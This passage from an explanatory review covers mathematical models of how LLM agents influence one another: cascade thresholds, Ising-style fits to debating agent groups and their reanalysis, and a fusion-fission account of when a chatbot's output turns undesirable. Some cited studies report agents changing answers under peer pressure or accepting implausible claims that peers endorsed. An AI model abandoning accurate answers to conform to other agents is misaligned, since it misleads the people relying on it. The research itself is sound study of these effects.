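q = s + (1 − s) Σ_k r_k A(k, q)

Here r_k is the share of links that lead to agents with k contacts. It exceeds those agents' share of the population when k is above average, because an agent with ten contacts is at the end of ten links. A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares because of its other k − 1 contacts. If each of those has shared with probability q, then

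A(k, q) = Σ_m C(k − 1, m) q^m (1 − q)^(k − 1 − m) F(m, k)

where C(k − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m contacts out of k − 1.

The modeller solves the equation by starting from q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result back into it. In the example with five contacts each, a seed of 8 per cent gives successive values of 0.08, 0.109, 0.126 and 0.137, which eventually settle at 0.174. A similar sum over all five contacts gives the final size of the cascade, 22 per cent of the agents. With a seed of 9 per cent, the values rise to 1 and everyone shares. The tipping point is a seed of about 8.5 per cent.

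### Leaving out the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini asked how much worse the forecast becomes if the modeller ignores the number of contacts. They averaged the measured response curves into one curve that depends only on the fraction of contacts who have shared, and used it for every agent. The table compares the resulting tipping seeds, the seed fractions at which the predicted cascade reaches half the agents.

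| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Tipping seed on the random network with five contacts: full response / average | Tipping seed on the hub network: full response / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 20% | 10.2% / 6.2% | 6.1% / 1% or less |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 2% | 21.1% / 18.5% | 13.3% / 1% or less |
| "The police should be defunded." | 23% | 13.5% / 11.3% | 9.9% / 1% or less |
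| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 82% | 5.8% / 4.5% | 4.4% / 1% or less |

On these two networks, the average curve always overstates how easily cascades start. On the sparsest network, with two contacts per agent, it overpredicts the spread of the migration and police posts but underpredicts that of the gun post, by up to half of all agents. Most agents there have few contacts, and a single sharer is often enough to persuade them to share the gun post. An agent with one sharer among three contacts shares that post with probability 0.82, but the average curve gives 0.45. With the full response, the cascade jumps to 73 per cent of agents from a seed of only 1.6 per cent, which the average curve does not predict.

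The plain average is an easy baseline to beat because it gives every number of contacts equal weight, however many agents have that number. On the hub network, agents with ten or more contacts are 11 per cent of the population but get 94 per cent of the weight in the plain average. Weighting the curves by how many agents they describe reduced the average error in final size from 14 to 9 percentage points, and weighting them by links reduced it to 7.6. But both weightings made the forecast worse in three of the twelve combinations of post and network.

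A response measured in one large group did even worse overall. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the curve for 155 contacts, the largest number they had measured. This curve gives two opposite forecasts, both wrong, depending on whether agents are assumed to respond to the fraction or the number of sharers. If they respond to the fraction, one sharer among three contacts is more than enough to make an agent share, and every network tips at the smallest seed tested, 0.5 per cent. If they respond to the number, an agent with five contacts can never see enough sharers, and the post hardly spreads beyond its seeds.

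### Why one correction factor is not enough

An average would still be useful if a modeller could correct its forecasts with a factor calculated from the network. Baumann and Starnini tested this by deriving a first-order formula for the error, which is accurate when the error is small:

error ≈ Σ W(m, k) × δF(m, k)

The error is the final size predicted with the full response minus the size predicted with the average. δF(m, k) is the corresponding difference in F for an agent with m sharers among k contacts. The weight W(m, k) measures how much that situation matters to the cascade:

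W(m, k) = (1 − s) × [p_k B(m, k) + χ R′ r_k B(m, k − 1)]

In this formula, p_k is the share of agents with k contacts, and B(m, n) is the probability that m of n contacts have shared. The first term is the direct effect on agents in that situation. The second is the effect they pass on to others, where R′ is how fast the final size grows with q. The factor χ is 1/(1 − g), where g is the average number of further sharing links that one extra sharing link produces. If g is 0.5, the knock-on effects double the original change in q, and if g is 0.9, they multiply it by ten. Near a tipping point, g approaches 1, so a small error in the response can change the forecast completely.

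A single factor can't replace this sum because the mistakes occur in different situations for different posts. If q is 0.1, an agent with three contacts has a 24 per cent chance of having exactly one sharer among them and a 0.1 per cent chance of having three. In the direct term, a mistake about agents with one sharer therefore counts about 240 times as much as an equally large mistake about agents with three. The differences δF can also be positive for one post and negative for another, as they were on the sparsest network, so a factor that improved one forecast would make the other worse.

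Results for the four posts confirm this. Responses to them departed from a pure fraction rule by nearly the same amount on an overall measure, between 0.13 and 0.15. But the ratio of forecast error to this departure typically differed by a factor of about two between posts on the same network.

The formula explains the error but doesn't reduce the measurements needed, because calculating δF requires the full response. On the random network with five contacts, its prediction of how far averaging moves the tipping seed was accurate to within about 10 per cent. It failed on the hub network, where the errors are too large for a first-order approximation.

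The number of queries needed to measure the full response depends mainly on the best-connected agents. No agent on the two random networks had more than 18 contacts, so 171 combinations and 34,200 queries per post would cover them. That is about as many queries as seven full cascades on the denser of these networks, each of which takes up to about 5,000. The hub network would need roughly two million queries per post, equal to more than 300 full cascades. A modeller who needs a forecast for only one hub network and one seed fraction might do better to run the agents.

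### A test the full response was expected to pass

With the full response, the theory's predictions were close to the results of the live cascades. On the random network with five contacts, the tipping seeds of the four posts ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent in the live runs and from 5.8 to 21.1 in the theory. On the hub network, they ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent in the live runs and from 4.4 to 13.3 in the theory. Baumann and Starnini attribute such gaps near tipping points to the limited size of the networks.

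They say this agreement is expected, because the agents have no memory and their prompts differ only in the post, m and k. The simulation draws each answer from the measured response, so a mismatch with the live population would most likely come from noise in the measurements or a mistake in the program. This part of the test is therefore closer to verification than to validation. The test of the mean-field theory was slightly harder, because the theory also assumes that networks contain few short loops and that well-connected agents don't tend to link to one another. The networks and the group outcomes were new, but the posts, the prompt and the language model were the same as in the measurement.

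The failure of the averages is more informative, because nothing in the design guaranteed that the number of contacts would matter.

Two posts spread earlier than their measured responses implied, the police post slightly and the post about limiting migration even less so. On both random networks, the live cascades of the police post were closer to the forecast from the average response than to the one from the full response. This means little on the sparsest network, where the two forecasts differed by only 1.3 percentage points on average, but they differed by 6.8 points on the denser network.

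Measurement error could explain a shift of this kind. A probability near 0.5 estimated from 200 queries has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. In the earlier example with five contacts, raising the probability of sharing after two contacts by that much, from 0.5 to 0.535, lowers the tipping seed from 8.5 to 7.8 per cent, so a seed of 8 per cent would reach everyone. Repeating the measurement with more queries in the few situations that matter most near the tipping point would show whether measurement error caused the deviations.

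### Tests the model could fail

Memory would make the test harder because one refusal could affect the next decision, and the product formula assumes that it doesn't. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had pairs of language models judge whether a text was sarcastic, then showed one model the other's conflicting answer and explanation. They scored influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change of answer). Llama 70B's influence on Qwen 72B was 0.13 when the prompt included Qwen's own earlier answer and 0.76 when it didn't. Qwen's influence on Llama was 0.53 in both cases. A response measured without memory might therefore describe a Llama agent with memory quite well but a Qwen agent with memory very badly.

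Memory can also invalidate the mean-field theory when agents keep meeting the same contacts. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) applied the single-agent tables from Flint and colleagues' naming games, which include five remembered encounters, to networks. With Llama's table for "old" and "young", populations of 1,000 or more agents never reached consensus when fully connected, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. Consensus disappeared again when the program reshuffled contacts before every interaction. A theory that treats an agent's contacts as independent would miss this effect, even with a perfect measurement of the single agent.

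Differences between personas can also make the product formula wrong. Suppose half the agents always share after one exposure and the other half never share. The average sharing probability is 0.5, so the formula predicts that 75 per cent will have shared after two exposures and 97 per cent after five, but the true figure stays at 50 per cent. The modeller would need to measure each persona's response separately.

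Real prompts can produce differences this extreme. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked agents running a small Qwen model to accept or decline weather forecasts that their peers had endorsed. Agents with a credulous persona accepted even implausible forecasts endorsed by one peer, while sceptical agents never accepted any. A plausible forecast needed three endorsements from experts to be accepted, but more than nine from unreliable peers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that a label describing a group's credibility affected answers more than the group's size did.

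Banerjee and Moghaddas also simulated groups of 30 agents, but their prompt restated every neighbourhood as a number out of ten peers, so their simulations can't show whether the number of contacts matters. They do show that clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to know one another, is worth testing. At the same average number of contacts, a belief reached 67 per cent of the agents on clustered networks and 43 per cent on more random ones. The theory that Baumann and Starnini used is less accurate on clustered networks, although *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) develops a version for some of them.

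We would also have to measure how the text of other agents' messages affects an agent, because a count of sharing contacts doesn't capture this. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the explanations and left only the answers, Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.53, while Qwen's influence on Llama fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

Each new language model would need its own measurement. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini did so when a minority disagreed. Baumann and Starnini expect that a population with several models would need a separate response for each model.

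They propose adding such details step by step, first a response for each persona and then one that depends on the agent's history, until the predicted and simulated cascades agree. Because those cascades are used to calibrate the model, the final version would still need to be tested on others, preferably with a new post or a different way of choosing the seeds. Baumann and Starnini chose their seeds at random, but their theory can also be applied when the best-connected agents share first, which could make a large difference. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues studied, overturning an established convention took a median of 16 per cent of the agents when they were placed at random, but only 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs.

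## An Ising model of debating agents and its independent reanalysis

When a prompt contains little more than a count of other agents' choices, a researcher can measure an agent's response by repeating the prompt many times. Agents that read one another's arguments, and trust some neighbours more than others, face too many situations for researchers to measure the response to each one. Researchers can instead record many discussions, fit a response function to some of them and test it on the rest. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, did this with about 10,000 groups and concluded that the collective behaviour of AI agents follows "compact and predictive dynamical laws". They published their data, and Itkin refitted related models to it the following month.

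### Friendly and unfriendly neighbours

Nearly all the groups had 32 agents running the same small language model: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers for eight rounds. The questions were 40 competition mathematics problems and 20 political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For the political statements, each agent had a persona based on a real person's survey profile. For the mathematics problems, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem.

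Some pairs of agents had a friendly or unfriendly tie. Every round, an agent received a two-sentence message from each neighbour. The prompt listed these messages under two headings, one for sources the agent tends to agree with and one for sources it tends to disagree with. It left out older messages and the agent's own earlier answers. The agent then answered the question five times, and the majority answer became its opinion.

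El and colleagues kept only the questions on which agents' repeated answers varied most, because agents that always give the same answer can't show any influence. They also told the agents to answer from intuition, without reasoning. The results therefore concern contested questions and quick answers, and may not apply to agents that reason at length.

With all four language models, groups switched from the wrong mathematical answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. On the political statements, groups drifted to the right with three of the four models. With Gemma, for example, the share of groups leaning right rose from 75 to 96 per cent.

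### From an energy function to an update rule

Let s_i be agent i's opinion, +1 or −1. Let J_ij be +1 if agents i and j have a friendly tie, −1 if they have an unfriendly one, and 0 if they have none. Let g_i be the agent's own leaning on the question. El and colleagues give the whole group an "energy":

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j J_ij s_i s_j − Σ_i g_i s_i

The energy is low when friendly neighbours agree, unfriendly neighbours disagree and agents follow their own leanings. Physicists use the same expression for the Ising model of a magnet. El and colleagues interpret the energy as social pressure and assume that agents tend to change in ways that reduce it.

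To find what one agent will do, hold everyone else's opinion fixed. The terms containing s_i add up to −s_i f_i, where

f_i = Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i

The factor ½ has gone because each pair of agents appears twice in the double sum. Choosing −1 instead of +1 raises the energy by 2f_i. In statistical physics, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−βE), where β is the inverse of temperature, so the odds of +1 against −1 are e^(2βf_i) to 1. Absorbing the constants into β and g_i gives the rule that El and colleagues fit:

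P(next s_i = +1) = σ(β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i)

Here σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) is the logistic function. The Curie-Weiss rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted has the same form, but in their rule every agent responds equally to the whole group.

The derivation assumes that one agent updates at a time, but these agents all answer at once, so the energy doesn't have to fall. Suppose two agents disagree and each strongly follows the other. They swap opinions every round, and the energy never changes. If only one of them updated, they would agree and the energy would fall.

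This is an ordinary logistic curve, like the Curie-Weiss rule, so a good fit is evidence that agents respond to the sum of their neighbours' opinions, but not evidence that they are minimising anything.

### Three couplings that are really two

With a single β, an unfriendly neighbour pushes an agent away exactly as hard as a friendly one pulls it closer. El and colleagues relaxed this with a version that has three couplings:

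P(next s_i = +1) = σ(β⁺ Σ_j J⁺_ij s_j + β⁻ Σ_j J⁻_ij s_j + β₀ Σ_j |J_ij| s_j + g_i)

J⁺ contains only the friendly ties, J⁻ contains only the unfriendly ones (still marked −1), and |J| counts every tie as +1. The coupling β₀ is therefore the effect of having a neighbour, whether the tie is friendly or unfriendly.

Call the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions F and the sum of the unfriendly neighbours' opinions U. The three social terms are β⁺F, −β⁻U and β₀(F + U), which add up to

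(β⁺ + β₀)F + (β₀ − β⁻)U

The predictions depend on only two numbers, the weight on F and the weight on U. Lowering β⁺ by 0.5 and raising both β⁻ and β₀ by 0.5 leaves the predictions unchanged, so no amount of data could determine all three couplings. El and colleagues point this out, but keep three couplings to make the comparison with the single-coupling rule explicit. They get unique values by fitting β₀ first and then holding it fixed.

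For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the weight on a friendly neighbour is 3.00 and the weight on an unfriendly one is −0.47. Suppose an agent with no leaning of its own has three friendly neighbours, two at +1 and one at −1, and one unfriendly neighbour at +1. The argument of σ is 3.00 × 1 − 0.47 × 1 = 2.53, so the agent chooses +1 with probability 0.93.

The weight on unfriendly neighbours is positive in six of the eight combinations of language model and question type, so these agents moved slightly towards neighbours they had been told they tend to disagree with. The single-coupling rule can't represent this, so it often performs badly.

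### One step ahead and eight rounds ahead

Agents usually keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change is right 62 to 87 per cent of the time. El and colleagues therefore score predictions by balanced accuracy. They sort the recorded transitions into four groups, by whether the agent changed its opinion and which opinion it ended up with, and average the accuracy over the groups. For one-step predictions, always predicting no change scores exactly 50 per cent, and so does always predicting the same opinion.

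They fitted the rules on half the questions and eight random networks. The table gives balanced accuracy on the other half of the questions and on held-out random networks. One-step predictions are before the slash and rollouts are after it. The "no interaction" baseline uses only the persona and the question. The "mean field" baseline adds the average opinion of the whole group.

| Agents and questions | Nobody changes | No interaction | Mean field | One coupling | Three couplings |
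|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 50.0 / 64.0 | 48.9 / 48.9 | 59.2 / 57.2 | 75.6 / 67.1 | 86.3 / 77.2 |
| Gemma, political | 50.0 / 59.3 | 59.6 / 59.6 | 67.9 / 65.8 | 61.3 / 59.9 | 75.1 / 66.8 |
| Qwen, political | 50.0 / 65.1 | 47.5 / 47.5 | 65.6 / 65.5 | 60.3 / 54.4 | 78.8 / 69.2 |
| Llama, political | 50.0 / 61.7 | 45.6 / 45.6 | 53.6 / 57.4 | 51.6 / 47.8 | 80.8 / 69.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 50.0 / 55.0 | 49.3 / 49.3 | 65.3 / 55.5 | 67.8 / 60.4 | 85.0 / 65.9 |
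| Gemma, mathematics | 50.0 / 62.2 | 59.1 / 59.1 | 72.7 / 68.3 | 59.7 / 59.2 | 80.8 / 68.4 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 50.0 / 53.2 | 45.4 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 61.1 | 49.8 / 48.3 | 85.2 / 64.2 |
| Llama, mathematics | 50.0 / 56.8 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.5 / 60.5 | 50.6 / 50.0 | 76.4 / 60.8 |

The three-coupling rule beats the best of the three baselines by 7 to 27 points when predicting one step ahead, but by only 0.1 to 13 points in rollouts. For Gemma and Llama on mathematics, knowing who talks to whom adds almost nothing to a forecast based on the group average. The "nobody changes" baseline scores above 50 in rollouts because it always predicts an agent's opening opinion, so it is right whenever the agent returns to that opinion.

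The rollouts look worse when judged by ordinary accuracy. On the same new questions and networks, at least one simple baseline beat the three-coupling rule in six of the eight rows. For Llama on political statements, always predicting the most common answer in the fitting data was right 87 per cent of the time, while the three-coupling rule was right 81 per cent of the time. El and colleagues also fitted a variant in which each agent updates with some probability per round. This variant did better, but at least one baseline still beat it in four rows.

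The abstract's claim that the model "outperforms all standard baselines" is true of balanced accuracy in these tests. That measure suits someone who wants to know which agents will change their minds, but ordinary accuracy or a direct forecast of the group average is more useful for finding out how many agents will hold each opinion at the end.

### New networks, staggered updates and newer agents

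El and colleagues also tested the three-coupling rule with GPT-4o-mini agents on kinds of network absent from the fitting data. On square grids, the rule scored 83.5 in rollouts on political statements and 70.9 on mathematics, while the best baselines scored 65.2 and 60.1. On triangular grids, it scored 73.2 and 59.7, while the best baselines scored 62.4 and 56.9. It scored highest, at 89.3 and 80.7, on "low-rank" networks, in which every agent's list of ties combines the same ten basic patterns.

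This is good evidence that the fitted weights describe how an agent treats its neighbours and aren't specific to one arrangement of them. But GPT-4o-mini also had the largest rollout leads on random networks, so the weights fitted to the other three language models might not transfer as well.

In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents reconsidered at random times, on average once every two rounds. El and colleagues refitted the models to these discussions, and the variant with partial updating beat the "nobody changes" baseline by only one or two points of ordinary accuracy in rollouts.

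A larger group combined two newer language models, with 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek V4 Flash. On political statements, the three-coupling rule scored 81.9 when predicting one step ahead and 70.4 in rollouts, both well above the baselines. On mathematics, it led by 80.0 to 75.0 in one-step predictions, but the mean-field baseline scored higher in rollouts, by 70.9 to 67.4.

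El and colleagues refitted the model to this group, then tested it on the same network, changing only the questions. The experiment shows that the same formula can describe a larger group of newer agents, but not that weights measured in groups of 32 would predict how a group of 64 behaves.

### The same set-up with different endings

A forecaster may care more about whether a group keeps its majority than about individual agents. El and colleagues sorted the groups into five outcomes by comparing each group's average opinion at the start and end. A group that starts with a clear majority can keep it, lose it or switch to the opposite one. A group that starts evenly split can stay split or form a majority.

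They then ran the fitted model from the real opening opinions, drawing each answer at random with the predicted probability. The predicted share of each outcome differed from the observed share by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for political statements, and by at most 10. The simulated agents switched answers back and forth too often, but those errors largely cancelled out at the group level.

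El and colleagues say this shows that the model produces the right mix of outcomes across groups, not that it predicts each group's outcome correctly. They don't report how well a simpler rule would do. A rule predicting that no agent changes position would be right about every group that kept its majority or stayed split.

They compared mixes of outcomes because individual runs are hard to reproduce. They ran each combination of personas, network and question four times, and the four runs often ended differently. Suppose identical set-ups end with a majority for A 60 per cent of the time and for B 40 per cent. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities could do no better than predict A every time, and it would be wrong in 40 per cent of runs.

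To estimate this ceiling, El and colleagues used each run to predict the other three. In the example, those predictions would be right 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the method somewhat understates how accurate a perfect model could be. The four runs also began with slightly different opinions, because the agents' first answers were random too. A model given those opening opinions might exceed a ceiling calculated from the set-up alone.

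Some set-ups are much more predictable. In two examples with the same question, the group kept its initial side in all four runs on a random network and switched sides in all four on a square grid.

### Refitting the public data

Itkin used 9,455 of the 9,600 published discussions, excluding those with inconsistent records. He asked whether information that improves predictions about individual agents also improves forecasts of the group.

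His models are logistic rules like the one in *Physics of Agents*, but his main versions ignore the persona and the question. The interaction-free model uses only the agent's current opinion, its opening opinion and the round number. The global model adds the group's average opinion. The network model also adds the numbers of friendly and unfriendly neighbours and the opinions held by each kind, and the history model adds values from two earlier rounds.

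Itkin scored individual predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the agent actually did, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. He scored group predictions by the absolute difference between the simulated and recorded average opinion, averaged over all rounds. Opinions run from −1 to 1, so a group error of 0.10 means the predicted share of agents on one side is off by 5 percentage points on average.

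On 18 held-out questions, the network model's log loss averaged 0.152 lower than the global model's (95 per cent interval 0.137 to 0.168). Its group error was lower by 0.032 (0.019 to 0.047), or about 1.6 percentage points of the group. Adding past opinions reduced the log loss by a further 0.012 but left the group error unchanged.

The gain in group forecasts was also less certain. When Itkin tested on new questions and on grids with only friendly ties, the network model still had clearly better log loss, but its advantage in group error was 0.024, with an interval of −0.006 to 0.056. The interval moved just above zero when he added information about personas and questions. When he divided the questions into fitting and test sets in five other ways, log loss improved clearly every time, but for new questions alone the interval for the group gain included zero in three of the five.

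The remaining errors are large. On new questions, the network model's average group error ranged from 0.13 for Qwen on political statements to 0.49 for Qwen on mathematics, or 6 to 24 percentage points of the group. Some of this error is noise in the target, because Itkin had only two to four recorded runs of each set-up for comparison.

Llama on political statements, with new questions and grids, shows how far the two scores can diverge.

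| Model | Log loss for individual agents | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction-free | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Global | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Network | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Each addition improved the individual predictions and worsened the group forecast. The model with the best individual predictions had three times the group error of the model without interaction. Itkin picked this case after seeing the results because the reversal was so clear, and it rests on only six questions, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often. In 14 of the 16 combinations of language model, question type and test, the network model forecast the group better than the global model did.

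### Why better individual predictions can give worse group forecasts

Log loss doesn't measure whether errors are in the same direction. Suppose every agent has a 50 per cent chance of answering A next. One model gives half the agents 55 per cent and the other half 45, while another gives everyone 52. The second model has the better log loss because its errors are smaller, but it overestimates the group's expected share of A answers by two points, while the first model predicts that share exactly. In a rollout, the extra A answers influence neighbours in the next round, so the error can grow. A model without interaction can't amplify its errors this way, which may be why it did so well in the Llama case.

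Better one-step predictions lower only a ceiling on the group error, which has a simple formula. Let O be any bounded quantity calculated from a discussion, such as the final average opinion, and let D be the path divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for whole discussions are from the true ones. Then

|true average of O − model's average of O| ≤ (range of O) × √(D/2)

D sums the errors in the one-step probabilities over all agents and rounds. It also includes a term for any dependence between agents' answers in the same round, because the model draws those answers independently.

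With 32 agents and eight rounds, D is a sum over 256 decisions. If each contributes 0.01, D is 2.56 and the ceiling on the error in the average opinion is 2 × √1.28, or 2.26. The average can never be wrong by more than 2, so this ceiling adds no information. To guarantee an error below 0.1, each decision could contribute at most about 0.00002.

### New discussions

Itkin also ran new discussions, starting every group with an even split of opinions. In three-round discussions among 16 to 128 agents, the network model had no clear advantage over the global one for either of the two language models he ran locally, versions of Qwen and Gemma. This is partly because in 9 of the 23 pairs of language model and question he could fit, every agent gave the same answer throughout the training data, which makes it impossible to tell from those data which information affects the agents' answers.

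Itkin fitted models only to four older questions, then tested them on 20 new statements without refitting. Adding past opinions improved the individual predictions for both Gemma and Qwen, but it improved the group forecasts only for Qwen and made them worse for Gemma.

The contrast between Gemma and Qwen might have come from the scoring method, because average absolute error can favor a wrong forecast over a correct one. If a group ends at +1 nine times out of ten and at −1 otherwise, its true average is 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.36. A forecast of +1 has a lower expected error, 0.20, even though it rules out −1. With squared error, the forecast of 0.8 scores better, at 0.36 against 0.40. Itkin rescored the forecasts with squared error and with a measure that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, and the contrast remained.

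He then tested it on new data. He chose 24 further statements, fixed the models and 28 comparisons in advance, and recorded 192 six-round discussions. The new data did not confirm the contrast for forecasts from the opening opinions. The estimated effects of adding past opinions were small, and the intervals for both language models included zero on both scores. These results don't prove that the effects are zero, but they are a good reason not to build an explanation on the earlier result.

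The same experiment included forecasts made after three observed rounds. One of the simple rules was a two-state model, which estimates just two probabilities from those rounds: that an agent at +1 stays there, and that an agent at −1 moves to +1. It uses no information about neighbours. The table gives the squared error for Qwen groups in rounds 4 to 6.

| Forecast | From the opening opinions | After three observed rounds |
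|---|---|---|
| Network model | 0.268 | 0.169 |
| Network model with past opinions | 0.256 | 0.149 |
| Network model adjusted to the observed rounds | not applicable | 0.144 |
| Nobody changes | 0.413 | 0.025 |
| Two-state model | 0.390 | 0.014 |

After three rounds, past opinions did help the network model, by 12 per cent. But the two-state model's error was about a tenth of the adjusted network model's, and even the prediction that nobody changes did far better than any network model. The groups had evidently moved most of the way by round 3. The "nobody changes" prediction does badly from the opening opinions because it assumes that the even split will last.

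The comparison was somewhat uneven because the two-state model was fitted entirely to the group it was forecasting, while the network model was fitted to four other questions and could adjust only its overall leaning. The network model was also fitted to three-round discussions, so in later rounds it had to extrapolate the effect of the round number. Limiting the round number to values seen in fitting cut its error from 0.169 to 0.090, still more than three times the error of the "nobody changes" forecast. For Gemma, most of these forecasts had similarly small errors after three rounds, and the two-state model had no clear advantage.

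Three-round discussions also leave some of the history model's weights undetermined. Itkin filled in missing early rounds with the opening opinion, so the opinion two rounds ago and the opening opinion are the same during the first three updates. Shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the fit, but it does change the forecasts from round 4 onwards.

Itkin also acknowledges that he set his later protocols after inspecting earlier results and did not register them with an outside body. He chose the statements by hand, and similar ones may have appeared in the language models' training data. He says that his models' errors are not evidence against the accuracy of El and colleagues' richer model, because his models use different information.

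### How much of a law is it?

It is fair to call the three-coupling rule "compact". For each language model and question type, it has 18 numbers that the data could determine, 16 for the agents' own leanings and two for the weights on neighbours. But only the form of the equation carries over from one language model to another. The weights have to be fitted again for each model and question type, and the weight on friendly neighbours ranges from 0.99 to 3.03.

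The claim that the network model is "predictive" is best supported for the next round. Both analyses find that neighbours' opinions help predict what an agent will do next, for all four language models and on new questions and networks. Over eight rounds, the network model outperforms simple rules by much less, and whether it outperforms them at all can depend on which score is used.

The word "laws" suggests that the fitted numbers describe causes, but the evidence for that is weaker. El and colleagues conclude, for example, that agents with the correct answer are more persuasive, based on a version of the model with separate couplings for correct and incorrect neighbours. For GPT-4o-mini, the coupling to a friendly neighbour is 2.29 if the neighbour is correct and 1.98 if it is wrong. If the correct answer is coded as +1, the neighbour contributes +2.29 or −1.98, which equals a pull of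 2.135 towards the neighbour's answer plus a constant push of 0.155 towards the correct one. The same numbers would therefore result if correct neighbours were no more persuasive than wrong ones, and each friendly tie made the agent slightly more likely to answer correctly, whatever the neighbour's answer.

An experimenter could investigate this by keeping the neighbours' answers and removing their arguments. Itkin tried something similar with opinion statements, replacing each explanation with a plain expression of agreement or disagreement. Gemma agents then agreed with the opinion statements 10.5 percentage points more often, while Qwen agents' overall rate of agreement didn't change. Neither his models nor the Ising model could predict the shift, because the neighbours' opinions were the same in both versions.

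El and colleagues also explain why opinions harden during a discussion. They add an adjustable temperature to the fitted model, run it for 500 rounds at each of 41 settings, and find the critical temperature, where the group's average opinion fluctuates most. The fitted model always lies below this temperature, in the range where an undecided group is unstable. But they ran this experiment only on the model, and it extends a rule fitted to eight rounds of agent discussion to 500. They leave interventions on ties, messages and opening opinions to future work, so although the model describes undisturbed discussions well, its ability to predict what happens when an operator interferes is untested.

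### Surrogate error and group size

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin examines a more drastic simplification, in which one average agent represents the population. He argues that how group size affects the error depends on what the agents see.

If everyone sees the same signal, such as a single inflation rate, the group differs from its predicted average only because of random variation. With N agents, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a group 100 times as large has a tenth of the error. If each community sees its own feed, everyone in a community shares the same deviation. Adding agents to the communities therefore eventually stops reducing the error, which levels off at a value that depends on the number of communities. If agents see only their neighbours, as in *Physics of Agents*, the error depends on the structure of the network and can even grow with the size of the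 group.

The average also depends on how an agent's probability of working changes with the signal. Suppose an agent that sees the true signal works with probability 0.90. Half the agents see a signal that is too high and work with probability 0.95, while the others see one that is too low and work with probability 0.75. The average is then 0.85, and adding more agents will not bring it to 0.90.

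Itkin saw this effect when he tested his predictions on responses fitted to DeepSeek's decisions as a simulated household. All five predictions held for spending decisions, but two failed for work decisions, where the error stayed at 0.018 instead of shrinking as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200. He later found that the curvature of the response accounts for exactly that error.

In these tests, the "true" society also consisted of agents following the fitted response. The tests therefore show how much averaging reduces accuracy, but not whether the fitted response matches live agents. A mistake in that response would remain at any group size. Itkin's later discussions among live agents tracked every agent separately, and the group error did not fall consistently between 16 and 128 agents.

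## Models from the physics of group formation: testing a claim to forecast

Biologists use fusion-fission models to describe herds and shoals that merge into larger groups and split apart. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) apply the idea to language models and claim to forecast when a chatbot's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. The population they model consists of the tokens (words and parts of words) inside one language model as it processes one conversation, not a society of agents. They forecast that model's next replies, so even a perfect result would not show how agents influence one another.

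### A formula for when the output shifts

A language model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. How much each earlier token contributes depends on a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in two vectors. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

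Johnson and Huo average the vectors of all the tokens in the conversation so far and call the result C. They then choose six phrases that stand for desirable output, such as "The Earth is round", and six for undesirable output, such as "The Earth is flat". They run both sets through the same model and average each, which gives B for the desirable set and D for the undesirable one. Their central quantity is

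x = C·(D − B)

It is positive when the conversation has a larger dot product with D than with B.

The formula for the timing comes from a simplified attention step. Suppose the conversation starts with one item, A, and the model has since produced n desirable items, each represented by B. The newest item is a B, so attention gives A a weight proportional to e^(B·A) and each B a weight proportional to e^(B·B). The total pull towards D rather than B is then proportional to

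e^(B·A) × A·(D − B) + n × e^(B·B) × B·(D − B)

The output shifts when this becomes positive. Setting it to zero, solving for n and writing C for the starting conversation A gives

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × e^(B·(C − B))

which Johnson and Huo round up to a whole number. If x is positive, the shift is immediate and n* is 0. If x is negative but B·(D − B) is positive, each desirable item adds a small push towards D, and the output shifts after n* of them. If both are negative, it never shifts.

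For example, let A = (0.5, −0.6), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.1, 0.5). Then x is −0.25, so the model starts with desirable output. B·(D − B) is 0.1, so n* is 2.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 1.5. The model therefore produces two desirable items before it shifts. If the first entry of D were 0.99 instead of 1.1, the model would never shift.

A delayed shift is possible only if D is a longer vector than B, because otherwise B·D can't exceed B·B. But language models usually rescale their vectors before each attention step, which removes much of the difference in length. Johnson and Huo's *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026) uses the vectors before rescaling, and argues that the omitted steps change the timing without removing the mechanism. It compares the theory to a paper plane, which can't capture all the details of modern aviation.

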